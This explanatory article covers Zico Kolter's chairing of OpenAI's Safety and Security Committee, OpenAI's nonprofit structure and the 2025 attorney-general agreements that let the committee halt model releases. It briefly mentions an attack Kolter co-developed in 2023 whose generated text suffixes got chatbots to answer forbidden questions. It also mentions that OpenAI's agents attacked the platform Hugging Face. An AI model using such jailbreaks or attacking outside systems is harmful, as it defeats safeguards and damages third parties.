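# Zico Kolter on OpenAI's Board and Safety and Security Committee

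## Who is Zico Kolter, and how did he come to chair OpenAI's safety committee?

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. Since September 2024 he has also chaired the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The committee, a small group of directors from OpenAI's nonprofit board, oversees safety and security across the company and can hold back a new AI model until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's concerns.

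A professor has this power over a commercial product because a charity legally controls OpenAI's business. This structure is several years older than the committee, and many of the arguments about the committee stem from it.

### The charity and the company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In the founding announcement, which Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted, they wrote that they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for the good of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They had a rival in mind. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and the founders did not want a company that answers to shareholders to be the one that built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at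 most economically valuable work. Its charitable purpose, which it calls its mission, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. (The wording has shifted over the years. In a 2026 essay from The Fletcher School, the writer objects that OpenAI has dropped a commitment to safety from its mission statement, though the company still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website.)

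OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal and governance experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring. But building large AI systems would take billions, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could accept investors' money. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary and that the mission would come before returns. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit, and barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

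A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Each director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for somebody else's benefit. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue directors who neglect it. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. State attorneys general enforce that duty. For OpenAI, those are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets. Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that every director had to further OpenAI's mission and that the principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Under that arrangement, a director who voted to hold back a profitable but dangerous model would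 have been fulfilling the duty to further that mission.

The question of what the duty requires day to day came up in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume several facts, including that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer testified that a board cannot accept that conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His answer suggests where an expert would draw the line, but because the question was hypothetical, it does not establish that the release happened that way.

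The structure changed again in October 2025, in what OpenAI calls its recapitalization. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose stated in its charter. The signatories of the open letter objected that by default only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and shareholders do better when directors favor profit. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain added that the directors of a PBC would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. Both letters predate OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the two attorneys general, which include a promise that safety and security decisions come before financial ones.

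The caps on investors' returns are gone, and everyone now holds ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company after the recapitalization, slightly less than Microsoft's share of roughly 27%. A stake that size would not normally bring control, but the Foundation alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every member of the Group's board and replace any of them at any time. Nonprofit control of OpenAI therefore depends on who sits on the Foundation's board and what they are willing to do.

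### November 2023

The best-known test of that willingness came before the SSC existed. In 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman (then chief executive), Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. As the Economist explained that year in *Non-profit motives*, a majority of the six could add or remove directors, and the board answered only to itself. This design was meant to let OpenAI resist investors who might prefer a quick profit.

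On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid enough with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within a week he was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last once the staff had turned against them.

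People close to these events still disagree about the reasons. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief at the time, later described the problem as one of trust. She testified in May 2026 that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both accounts can be true, but a breakdown of trust is a safety problem for a board even when no particular model is at issue, because directors learn most of what they know about a model from the executives they supervise.

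### Kolter's work before OpenAI

Kolter was not on the board during any of this, but he was close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend its launch party at an AI conference in 2015, he told the Associated Press for its profile *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). He was 42 when the profile appeared. He had begun studying AI in the early 2000s as a first-year student at Georgetown University, when the subject was obscure. He recalled that researchers called their field machine learning because "AI" was the name of an older field that had overpromised.

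Zico Kolter earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2010, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and joined Carnegie Mellon in 2012. For most of his career he has also worked in industry, as chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai, in senior research posts at the engineering firm Bosch, and as co-founder of the security startup Gray Swan AI. His website lists a Sloan Fellowship, a young-faculty award from the US defence research agency DARPA, and best-paper prizes from several major conferences in the field.

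On 15 June 2024, before he had any role at OpenAI, Kolter succeeded Roni Rosenfeld as head of Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department. He is the sixth head of the department, which dates from 2006 and was the first academic department of its kind. In the university's announcement, he said that in most sciences ten or twenty years pass between a basic idea and its use in the world, while machine learning results appear in products a few months after publication. He also complained that researchers often do not know what data went into the models that everyone is using.

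Much of his research concerns what happens when somebody tampers with a model's input. An image classifier that labels photographs correctly can go badly wrong after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. Researchers can look for such failures by attacking the model, but a model that withstands a thousand attacks may still fail on the next one. Kolter has worked on guarantees of robustness. A classifier is provably robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every altered input *x* + δ in which the alteration δ is no larger than a small distance ε. There are too many such inputs to check one by one, but researchers can calculate an outer boundary around everything the network could output for them, then train the network until every output inside that boundary gives the correct label.

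When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, it credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness of this kind. It also mentioned his work on putting hard constraints inside a neural network, where one layer solves a small optimization problem whose answer has to satisfy the constraints whatever the rest of the network does.

These guarantees cover only alterations of a size chosen in advance. That suits photographs better than chatbots, whose users can type anything. Kolter's best-known work on chatbots is an attack he developed with colleagues in 2023. Their system automatically generated strings of text that, when added to a forbidden question, got models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard to answer it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a programme established by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt has since funded him to study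 why an attack developed against one model so often works on others.

By the summer of 2024, Kolter had spent years on the part of AI safety that deals with adversaries trying to make a system misbehave. In its announcement, OpenAI described his field more broadly, as safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and robustness, but the work it listed was mostly about robustness.

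### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI formed the committee at a bad moment. Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company a few weeks before. They had led its Superalignment team, whose subject was how to govern AI systems more capable than people, and other members of the team had gone too, as Board Stewardship's *Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors* recounts. Leike was blunt about the reasons. He said that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities for quite some time, as quoted by Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. (Exits of this sort have gone on since. When the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and OpenAI merged safety with research, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*,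 placed it in a long line of them.)

On 28 May 2024 the board announced the new Safety and Security Committee. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. Five senior employees joined them:

- Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist
- Aleksander Madry, who ran preparedness (the team that measures dangerous capabilities)
- Matt Knight, who ran security
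- Lilian Weng, who was in charge of safety systems
- John Schulman, who led the work on alignment

The committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. The board would then review the results, and OpenAI would publish an update on whatever it adopted. Two former government cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, would serve as outside advisers. In the same post, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, so the review would take place while the model that most needed it was already in training.

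Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, namely Altman and the five team heads. Madry, Weng and Knight ran some of the processes that the committee was to evaluate, and Leike had just publicly criticised Altman's priorities. Fortune (2024) remarked on the day the committee was announced that Altman's oversight of it could draw scrutiny. But a review that has to be finished in 90 days needs people who know how the company tests its models, and nobody outside knew that as well as they did. The committee could also only advise, and the board, where Altman was the only executive, made the decisions. Still, advice from the people in charge of a process is a weak check on it, however honest they are.

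In June the board appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and on 8 August it appointed Kolter. Both came from outside OpenAI and joined the committee. Taylor said Kolter would add "deep technical understanding", and OpenAI called him an invaluable "technical director" for its governance. He was the board's only AI researcher, according to a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette report carried by The Bradford Era. The reporter thought his arrival should help balance the criticism that the committee consisted mostly of insiders.

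That week, Schulman, who sat on the committee, left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, and Brockman began a sabbatical. US senators were also waiting for OpenAI to answer a letter asking about its safety testing, its employment practices and "the integrity of the company's governance structure", and had set a deadline of 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

Before joining the board, Kolter had told the Post-Gazette after the 2023 attack, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." As he set off to meet his fellow directors, he told the newspaper that bigger systems would need more automated ways of assessing their safety. Neither remark is a plan for a board committee, but the first is slightly at odds with joining one. A director is not an employee, but he is not an outside auditor either, because he owes a duty to the organisation he oversees and depends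 on it for information.

His public statements from these weeks suggest he was wary of the more dramatic comparisons. The programme notes for *Zico Kolter*, his interview with Stebbings (2024), published on 3 September, include his reasons for rejecting the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons.

### From advice to oversight

The 90 days ended on 26 August, and OpenAI published the outcome on 16 September. Altman was no longer on the committee, Kolter was its chair, and the committee had a say over product launches. Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* (2024) noted that the change followed the committee's own recommendations to the board, so the committee had proposed a membership without Altman while he was still on it. Morris thought the purpose was to settle concerns about conflicts of interest, which seems right, although OpenAI did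 not give a reason.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) groups the recommendations under five headings, all of which the company said it was adopting:

1. **Independent governance.** The SSC becomes an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair.
2. **Security.** OpenAI divides up information more tightly inside the company and hires more people for round-the-clock security operations. It also considers setting up a centre through which AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
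3. **Transparency.** OpenAI looks for more ways to explain its safety work, beyond the system cards in which it sets out a new model's capabilities and risks.
4. **Outside collaboration.** OpenAI seeks more independent testing of its models. It points to work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the safe use of AI in bioscience, and to new research agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.
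5. **A single safety framework.** OpenAI brings its launch procedures together in one framework, with clearly defined criteria that a model must meet before launch. The SSC approves the framework.

The first and fifth carry the most weight because they gave the committee actual functions. The second, third and fourth consist largely of things OpenAI was already doing or said it would explore, and outsiders would find it hard to tell later whether the company had kept to them. The difference from the May committee is easiest to see side by side.

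| | From 28 May 2024 | From 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, also chairman of the board | Zico Kolter |
| OpenAI executives and staff | Altman and five heads of technical teams | None |
| Role | Recommends measures to the full board | Oversees the safety and security processes for building and releasing models |
| Model launches | No stated power | Can delay a release, "along with the full board", until OpenAI addresses safety concerns |
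| Safety framework | Evaluates existing processes and helps to develop them | Approves the framework that sets the criteria for launch |
| Information | No stated entitlement | Briefings from company leadership on safety evaluations of major models, regular technical reports, reports on models after release, contact with safety and security staff |

An oversight committee can act on its own judgment, whereas an advisory committee's recommendations have no effect unless somebody else acts on them. An oversight committee is also entitled to information before a launch. In practice this may matter as much as the power to delay, since a committee can't delay a launch over a problem it learns about only afterward. OpenAI said that the SSC had already reviewed the safety evaluations of its new model o1 and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch.

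However, the wording leaves it unclear whether the committee can stop a launch alone or needs the other directors to agree. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise oversight of launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release" and did not mention the full board. Kolter put it more mildly in November 2025, when he told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He also said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authority the committee already had. If so, the decisive change in its powers came in a company blog post in September 2024, and the 2025 agreements gave outside regulators a stake in it.

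The committee was also "independent" only in the sense that no executive or employee sat on it. Its four members were all OpenAI directors, and all had sat on the old committee. Kolter had joined that committee in August, and ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024) notes that the other three moved across from it too. As directors, they shared responsibility for the whole organisation, which was then seeking new investment at a reported valuation of $150 billion. Directors in that position can stop a launch, but they will also know what stopping it would cost the organisation.

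Nakasone brought security experience from leading the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. Much of the committee's work is making sure OpenAI protects its systems from intruders. Seligman, a lawyer, had been executive vice president and general counsel of Sony Corporation, and had earlier defended clients including President Bill Clinton. D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora. He was the only one of the four who had been a director in November 2023, when the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

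That left Kolter as the only member who does AI research. When OpenAI's staff presented a safety evaluation, the other three had to rely mainly on him to judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether a safeguard would hold up against a determined attacker. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added another specialist, Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Kolter remained chair.

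## What powers do the 2025 agreements give the committee and its chair?

For its first year under Kolter, the SSC's powers rested on a resolution of OpenAI's board and a company blog post, and the board could have changed either on its own. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to block. In October 2025, in exchange for their agreement not to object, OpenAI gave up some of the board's freedom through a series of written promises, several of them about the committee.

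OpenAI made its promises to California in the state Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025, "the California memorandum"), a six-page agreement dated 27 October. Delaware's Statement of No Objection ("the Delaware statement"), issued the next day, contains largely similar commitments.

### Why two states had a say

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* recounts that OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission. By 2025 its main asset was control of a business worth around $500 billion. If the directors gave up that control for too little, the public would bear the loss. The attorneys general can sue a charity's directors, but members of the public generally cannot.

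Delaware has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI was incorporated there in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, meaning one without shareholders. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

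California relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The Act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both. When OpenAI (2017) registered as a charity in California, it used a form issued under the Act.

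Mat Marshall, a spokesperson for Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, said that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

### How the plan changed under review

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. That December OpenAI published its plan, under which the new PBC would "run and control" the business and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been rich, but it would have had no more say over OpenAI's models than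 any other minority shareholder, so a safety committee on its board would have had nothing to oversee.

In May 2025 the board changed course and decided that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta by letter that its directors had made this decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both accounts can be true, though Jennings's office gives the attorneys general more of the credit. OpenAI also had a strong reason to want the matter settled, because many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds over the nonprofit's role, a complaint it made in the same letter, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

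The nonprofit's "control" of the new company could still have meant very little. Not for Private Gain, the campaign against the restructuring, pointed out that month that OpenAI had apparently not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors.

Safety became part of the negotiation on 5 September 2025, when Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). OpenAI had strong reason to respond because it was still waiting for the two officials to approve its new plan, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* explains. They reminded the board that the plan was "subject to review" and added that OpenAI needed adequate measures "to not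 harm" before it could turn to benefiting humanity, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter AGs Continue Criticism of AI Chatbots*.

Bonta and Jennings wrote in their letter that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment, and that their offices would enforce it. An attorney general who takes that view can treat a careless release as a breach of the charity's purpose as well as a consumer-protection problem. That view also explains why an agreement about shares and corporate control has several paragraphs about a safety committee.

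OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October, and the memorandum followed two weeks later. Bonta's office had by then been investigating for a year and a half. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he announced that he had secured concessions under which "safety will be prioritized".

### What OpenAI promised about the committee

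Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the memorandum deal with the SSC.

In **paragraph 8**, OpenAI agreed that on "safety and security issues" the directors of OpenAI Group would not balance competing interests the way a PBC's directors ordinarily do. They may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers everything the SSC's members do as members of the committee.

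OpenAI put this rule in the Group's certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with Delaware. The memorandum cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which a board manages the company's affairs except where the law or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate binds directors in a way that a company policy doesn't. The rule is also hard to remove because the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend that part of the certificate.

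Still, considering only the mission doesn't require a director to put safety first. A director could sincerely argue that humanity will benefit from having a useful model sooner, or that revenue from it will pay for safety research, but is not allowed to argue that shareholders are owed a return. It may be hard to tell which of these reasons actually motivates a director, since they all lead to the same vote.

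The Foundation is a stockholder too. Besides its 26% stake, it has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releases. Read literally, paragraph 8 forbids directors to weigh that payout in a safety decision, because it excludes stockholders' financial interests without exception, but the directors would still know about the payout.

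Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the Foundation and gives it power over the company. Keeping it in the Foundation matters because the attorneys general supervise charities. If OpenAI had moved the committee to the Group's board, its members would have been directors of a for-profit company, largely outside that supervision.

The committee also keeps its authority for "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes for developing and deploying models at OpenAI and the companies it controls. The nonprofit's board granted this authority on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's new role. It did so by unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs in place of a vote at a meeting.

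A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic power to give orders to another corporation, so OpenAI promised that the Foundation and the Group would sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over what the Group does on safety and security. The right was to match the committee's "current practice" before the restructuring. The attorney general gets a copy of the contract and any material amendment.

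An approval right is stronger than a right to object. On the natural reading, the Group needs the committee's approval before it acts, and silence does not count as approval. The word "effective" makes this a little less certain. It could mean that the right has to work in practice, or only that the arrangement amounts to an approval right under another name. The phrase "current practice" ties the right to how the committee had been working until then, which few people outside OpenAI could have known.

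Paragraph 10 sets the rules for the chair, who must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the Group. OpenAI agreed that Kolter would hold the post when the recapitalization closed. The chair may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and receives whatever information that board regularly gets, plus anything else the board receives about AI safety and security.

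Kolter is therefore an observer on the Group's board, who can listen and read the papers but cannot vote. OpenAI placed every other Foundation director of the time on both boards, which it said would "avoid fragmented governance". The arrangement spares Kolter a conflict that his colleagues have. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who sat on the committee with him, were also directors of the Group, so they had to weigh shareholders' interests on every subject except safety and security, where they had to leave those interests out.

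Kolter gives up a vote on the Group's board and can only observe when it votes. That board decides on budgets, senior executives and strategy, which shape how much safety work gets done long before a model is ready to launch. He keeps his vote on the Foundation's board, which appoints the Group's directors.

Kolter's right to information also has a gap, because it covers only what the Group's board receives. If managers keep a problem from the board, or don't recognise it as one, this paragraph does not entitle him to hear of it. He would have to rely on the briefings and staff contact that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024.

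**Paragraph 11** contains the power that newspapers reported. The SSC "has and will continue to have" authority to require mitigation measures, up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release. Those thresholds come from OpenAI's own safety policy, which management applies. The clause lets the committee decide that the company's tests were not good enough. Without it, managers could have argued that a model that passes the tests should be released, and that the committee should only check whether staff ran them properly.

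The paragraph also partly settles whether the committee can stop a launch alone, which OpenAI's earlier wording had left unclear, because it gives the authority to the SSC and does not mention the full board. This is probably the memorandum's most important addition, if Kolter is right that it mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. Some doubt remains because paragraph 9 refers to the 2024 resolution, in which the board may have reserved a role for itself.

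Delaware obtained the same commitments in paragraphs 6 to 9 of its statement. Its mission-only rule, which Not for Private Gain reproduces, is nearly word for word the same as California's. The main difference is that it refers to the "PBC directors" rather than the "PBC Board", which if anything makes it clearer that the rule binds each director individually. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" and describes Kolter as the chair "initially". The summary omits the approval right, but Not for Private Gain cites paragraph 7 of the statement for it.

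### A model that passes every threshold

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a new model in two weeks. Staff have tested it under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, and none of the policy's thresholds block the release. But the committee's members read the results and think a patient attacker could get around the safeguards, so they want another month of work.

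Under paragraph 11, the committee members can insist on their decision even if the model has passed the thresholds. They must base that decision on the mission alone, but they don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the memorandum sets no standard of evidence. It also doesn't require them to give written reasons.

The managers could take the dispute to the Group's board. The directors there would also have to consider only the mission, so none of them could properly vote for release to stop a competitor from taking OpenAI's customers. Even if they honestly concluded that the mission favoured release, they would still need the committee's approval, so the objection should stand, provided the contract between the two corporations does what paragraph 9 describes.

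The Foundation's board could get around the committee by changing its authority or its members. The board gave the committee its authority, and a board can normally change a committee that it created. The directors would have to notify Bonta before materially narrowing the SSC's authority, but the memorandum would not require them to notify anybody if they replaced some of its members. They would have less choice over the chair, who cannot be a director of the Group. For almost a year after the recapitalization, Kolter was the only person on the Foundation's board who qualified. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, records that Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 added a second. A board that changed the committee to get the decision it wanted would risk a lawsuit over its duty to the mission, but the model might be on sale by the time a court heard the case.

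The Foundation's board could also back the committee by dismissing and replacing the Group's directors if the Group went ahead without approval. Investors have a weaker power to remove directors. According to Not for Private Gain, shareholders can remove directors of the Group by a two-thirds vote, though the investors cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At one vote per share, and with the Foundation voting its 26% against them, the investors would need about nine-tenths of the other shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. This makes it difficult for shareholders to act against a cautious board, though the possibility of removal may still worry a director who hopes to keep the seat.

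If OpenAI released the model over the committee's objection, these are the people who might go to court:

| Who | What they could claim | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation | The Group broke the approval contract | Most of the directors who would have to authorise the suit also direct the Group |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI broke the memorandum, which sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco | The attorney general has to find out first, and the memorandum sets no penalty |
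| Either attorney general | The Foundation's directors failed in their duty to the mission | Courts are reluctant to second-guess directors who acted in good faith |
| Shareholders with at least 2% of the Group | The Group's directors put profit into a safety decision | Shareholders usually gain from a release |
| Users, employees and the public | Nothing under the agreements, which bind only OpenAI and the states | They can complain to the attorneys general, or sue under other laws if the model harms them |

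The opposite case, in which the committee approves a model it should have stopped, is harder to police because nobody inside OpenAI has broken a contract. Not for Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could still intervene if the committee had approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members would have breached their duty to the mission. That seems right in principle, but a state's lawyers would have to prove why the directors approved it, and the memorandum doesn't require the committee to keep a record. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to demand documents written at the time of each major decision.

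Both states have said they are willing to sue. Two days after the deal, Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta has since sued both the Foundation and the Group, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The laws cited at the head of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and he could have used them against any business, with or without a memorandum. But the suit suggests that a nonprofit that oversees a company's safety can be sued alongside it.

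### What the text leaves open

The chair has little job security. OpenAI promised that Kolter would be chair at closing and that any chair would stay off the Group's board. It did not promise him a fixed term, so it could replace him the following week without breaking the memorandum. A fixed term would have protected him, until it ended, from being removed by colleagues for voting to halt a launch.

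The committee's powers have somewhat more protection, though less than other parts of the deal. Under paragraph 19 the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- an amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its special shares
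- moving either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all the material facts, or it doesn't count as filed. The attorney general may also hire experts to review the proposal and charge the Foundation for their work.

Material changes to the SSC's authority are not on the list. Paragraph 11 requires only "advance notice" of them and sets no number of days, so OpenAI could arguably give notice one day before making a change. OpenAI need only provide amendments to the approval contract "promptly", which could mean after they take effect. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto in any of these cases. The number of days matters because the state can use that time to object or ask a court for an order.

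OpenAI did not agree to regular meetings between the state and the SSC, though these might have made up for some of this. Instead, the directors on the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must make themselves available to Bonta's office twice a year, and the company sends senior managers every quarter.

It is also unclear what the committee can do before a model is ready for release. The strongest measure that paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release, but a model can do harm earlier, while staff are training it or using it inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The committee's oversight extends to "model development", and a broad reading of "mitigation measures" would let it suspend a training run. OpenAI could argue for a narrow reading, in which "up to and including" makes halting a release the limit of the committee's power and stopping development exceeds it.

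As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the 2024 resolution that defines the SSC's authority nor the contract language that creates its approval right, according to the one-year assessment by Not for Private Gain (2026). The campaigners could not tell whether the contractual right was still in place, and listed OpenAI as "presumed compliant". They also asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a stock-market listing, which the company was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Bonta's office should have the contract, so the state can check it even if the public can't. Christiano, who joined the committee that month, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders do not yet have the text they would need to verify the committee's own powers.

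The largest gap is that the memorandum does not define "safety and security", the phrase that determines when directors must ignore profit and when the Group needs the committee's approval. It surely covers testing whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, but other cases are less clear. Not for Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such a contract counts. It is also unclear whether harm to young users counts. Bonta and Jennings plainly regarded it as a safety matter in September 2025, but OpenAI's promise to reduce risks to teenagers is in a separate paragraph that doesn't mention the SSC. The memorandum does not give anyone the power to decide which questions are about safety. If the Group's managers get to decide, they also determine which questions the committee sees.

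### How people read the deal in 2025

Robert Bartlett, who teaches law and business at Stanford and has studied venture capital for three decades, told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. He thought it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way. He would not predict that it would work, saying that would depend on who sat on the committee, how active they were and what their relationship to OpenAI was.

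Not for Private Gain had spent most of the year trying to stop the restructuring, and it still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But it called the deal "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule and the power to halt releases. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, described those two provisions to Obsolete as "silver linings". Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the result was better than he had expected because the directors' duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a continuing means of enforcement.

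The agreements give the nonprofit more power than the December 2024 plan, which would have left it no say over safety. They give it less than the structure in force since 2019, under which it managed the whole business and the mission came first in every decision. Not for Private Gain objected that the new rule puts the mission first only on safety and security, so that on other subjects, such as lobbying, OpenAI may now weigh its investors' interests against the public's. It also criticized the loss of an earlier commitment that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI once OpenAI had built it.

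Others thought the paragraphs would make little difference while nearly the same people sat on both boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, one of more than 60 California nonprofits in a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a committee that was truly independent of profit motives. The coalition had asked that OpenAI hand its charitable assets to a separate nonprofit. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, had set a precedent when it moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. A separate foundation would have had no divided loyalties, but it would also have had no committee inside OpenAI with the power to stop a release unless the states had negotiated one.

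Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit, and compared it to a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests. Public Citizen had earlier written in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the combined OpenAI enterprises had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

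Weissman's objection is about how the board behaves, so no wording in the memorandum could have answered it. The old board did once try to impose its will, by dismissing Altman, but its failure supports Weissman more than it refutes him. However, dismissing a popular chief executive is a much larger step than asking for another month of testing, and directors who could never repeat the dismissal might still ask for more testing. When Weissman spoke, there was no public account of the committee having done this, but Kolter gave one under oath the following May.

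## How does a model release reach the committee, and has it ever delayed one?

On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had held up others by asking for more information. The significance of these requests depends on what happens to a model before the committee reviews it. By then, OpenAI's staff have tested the model, a staff group has judged the results, and managers have a launch in mind.

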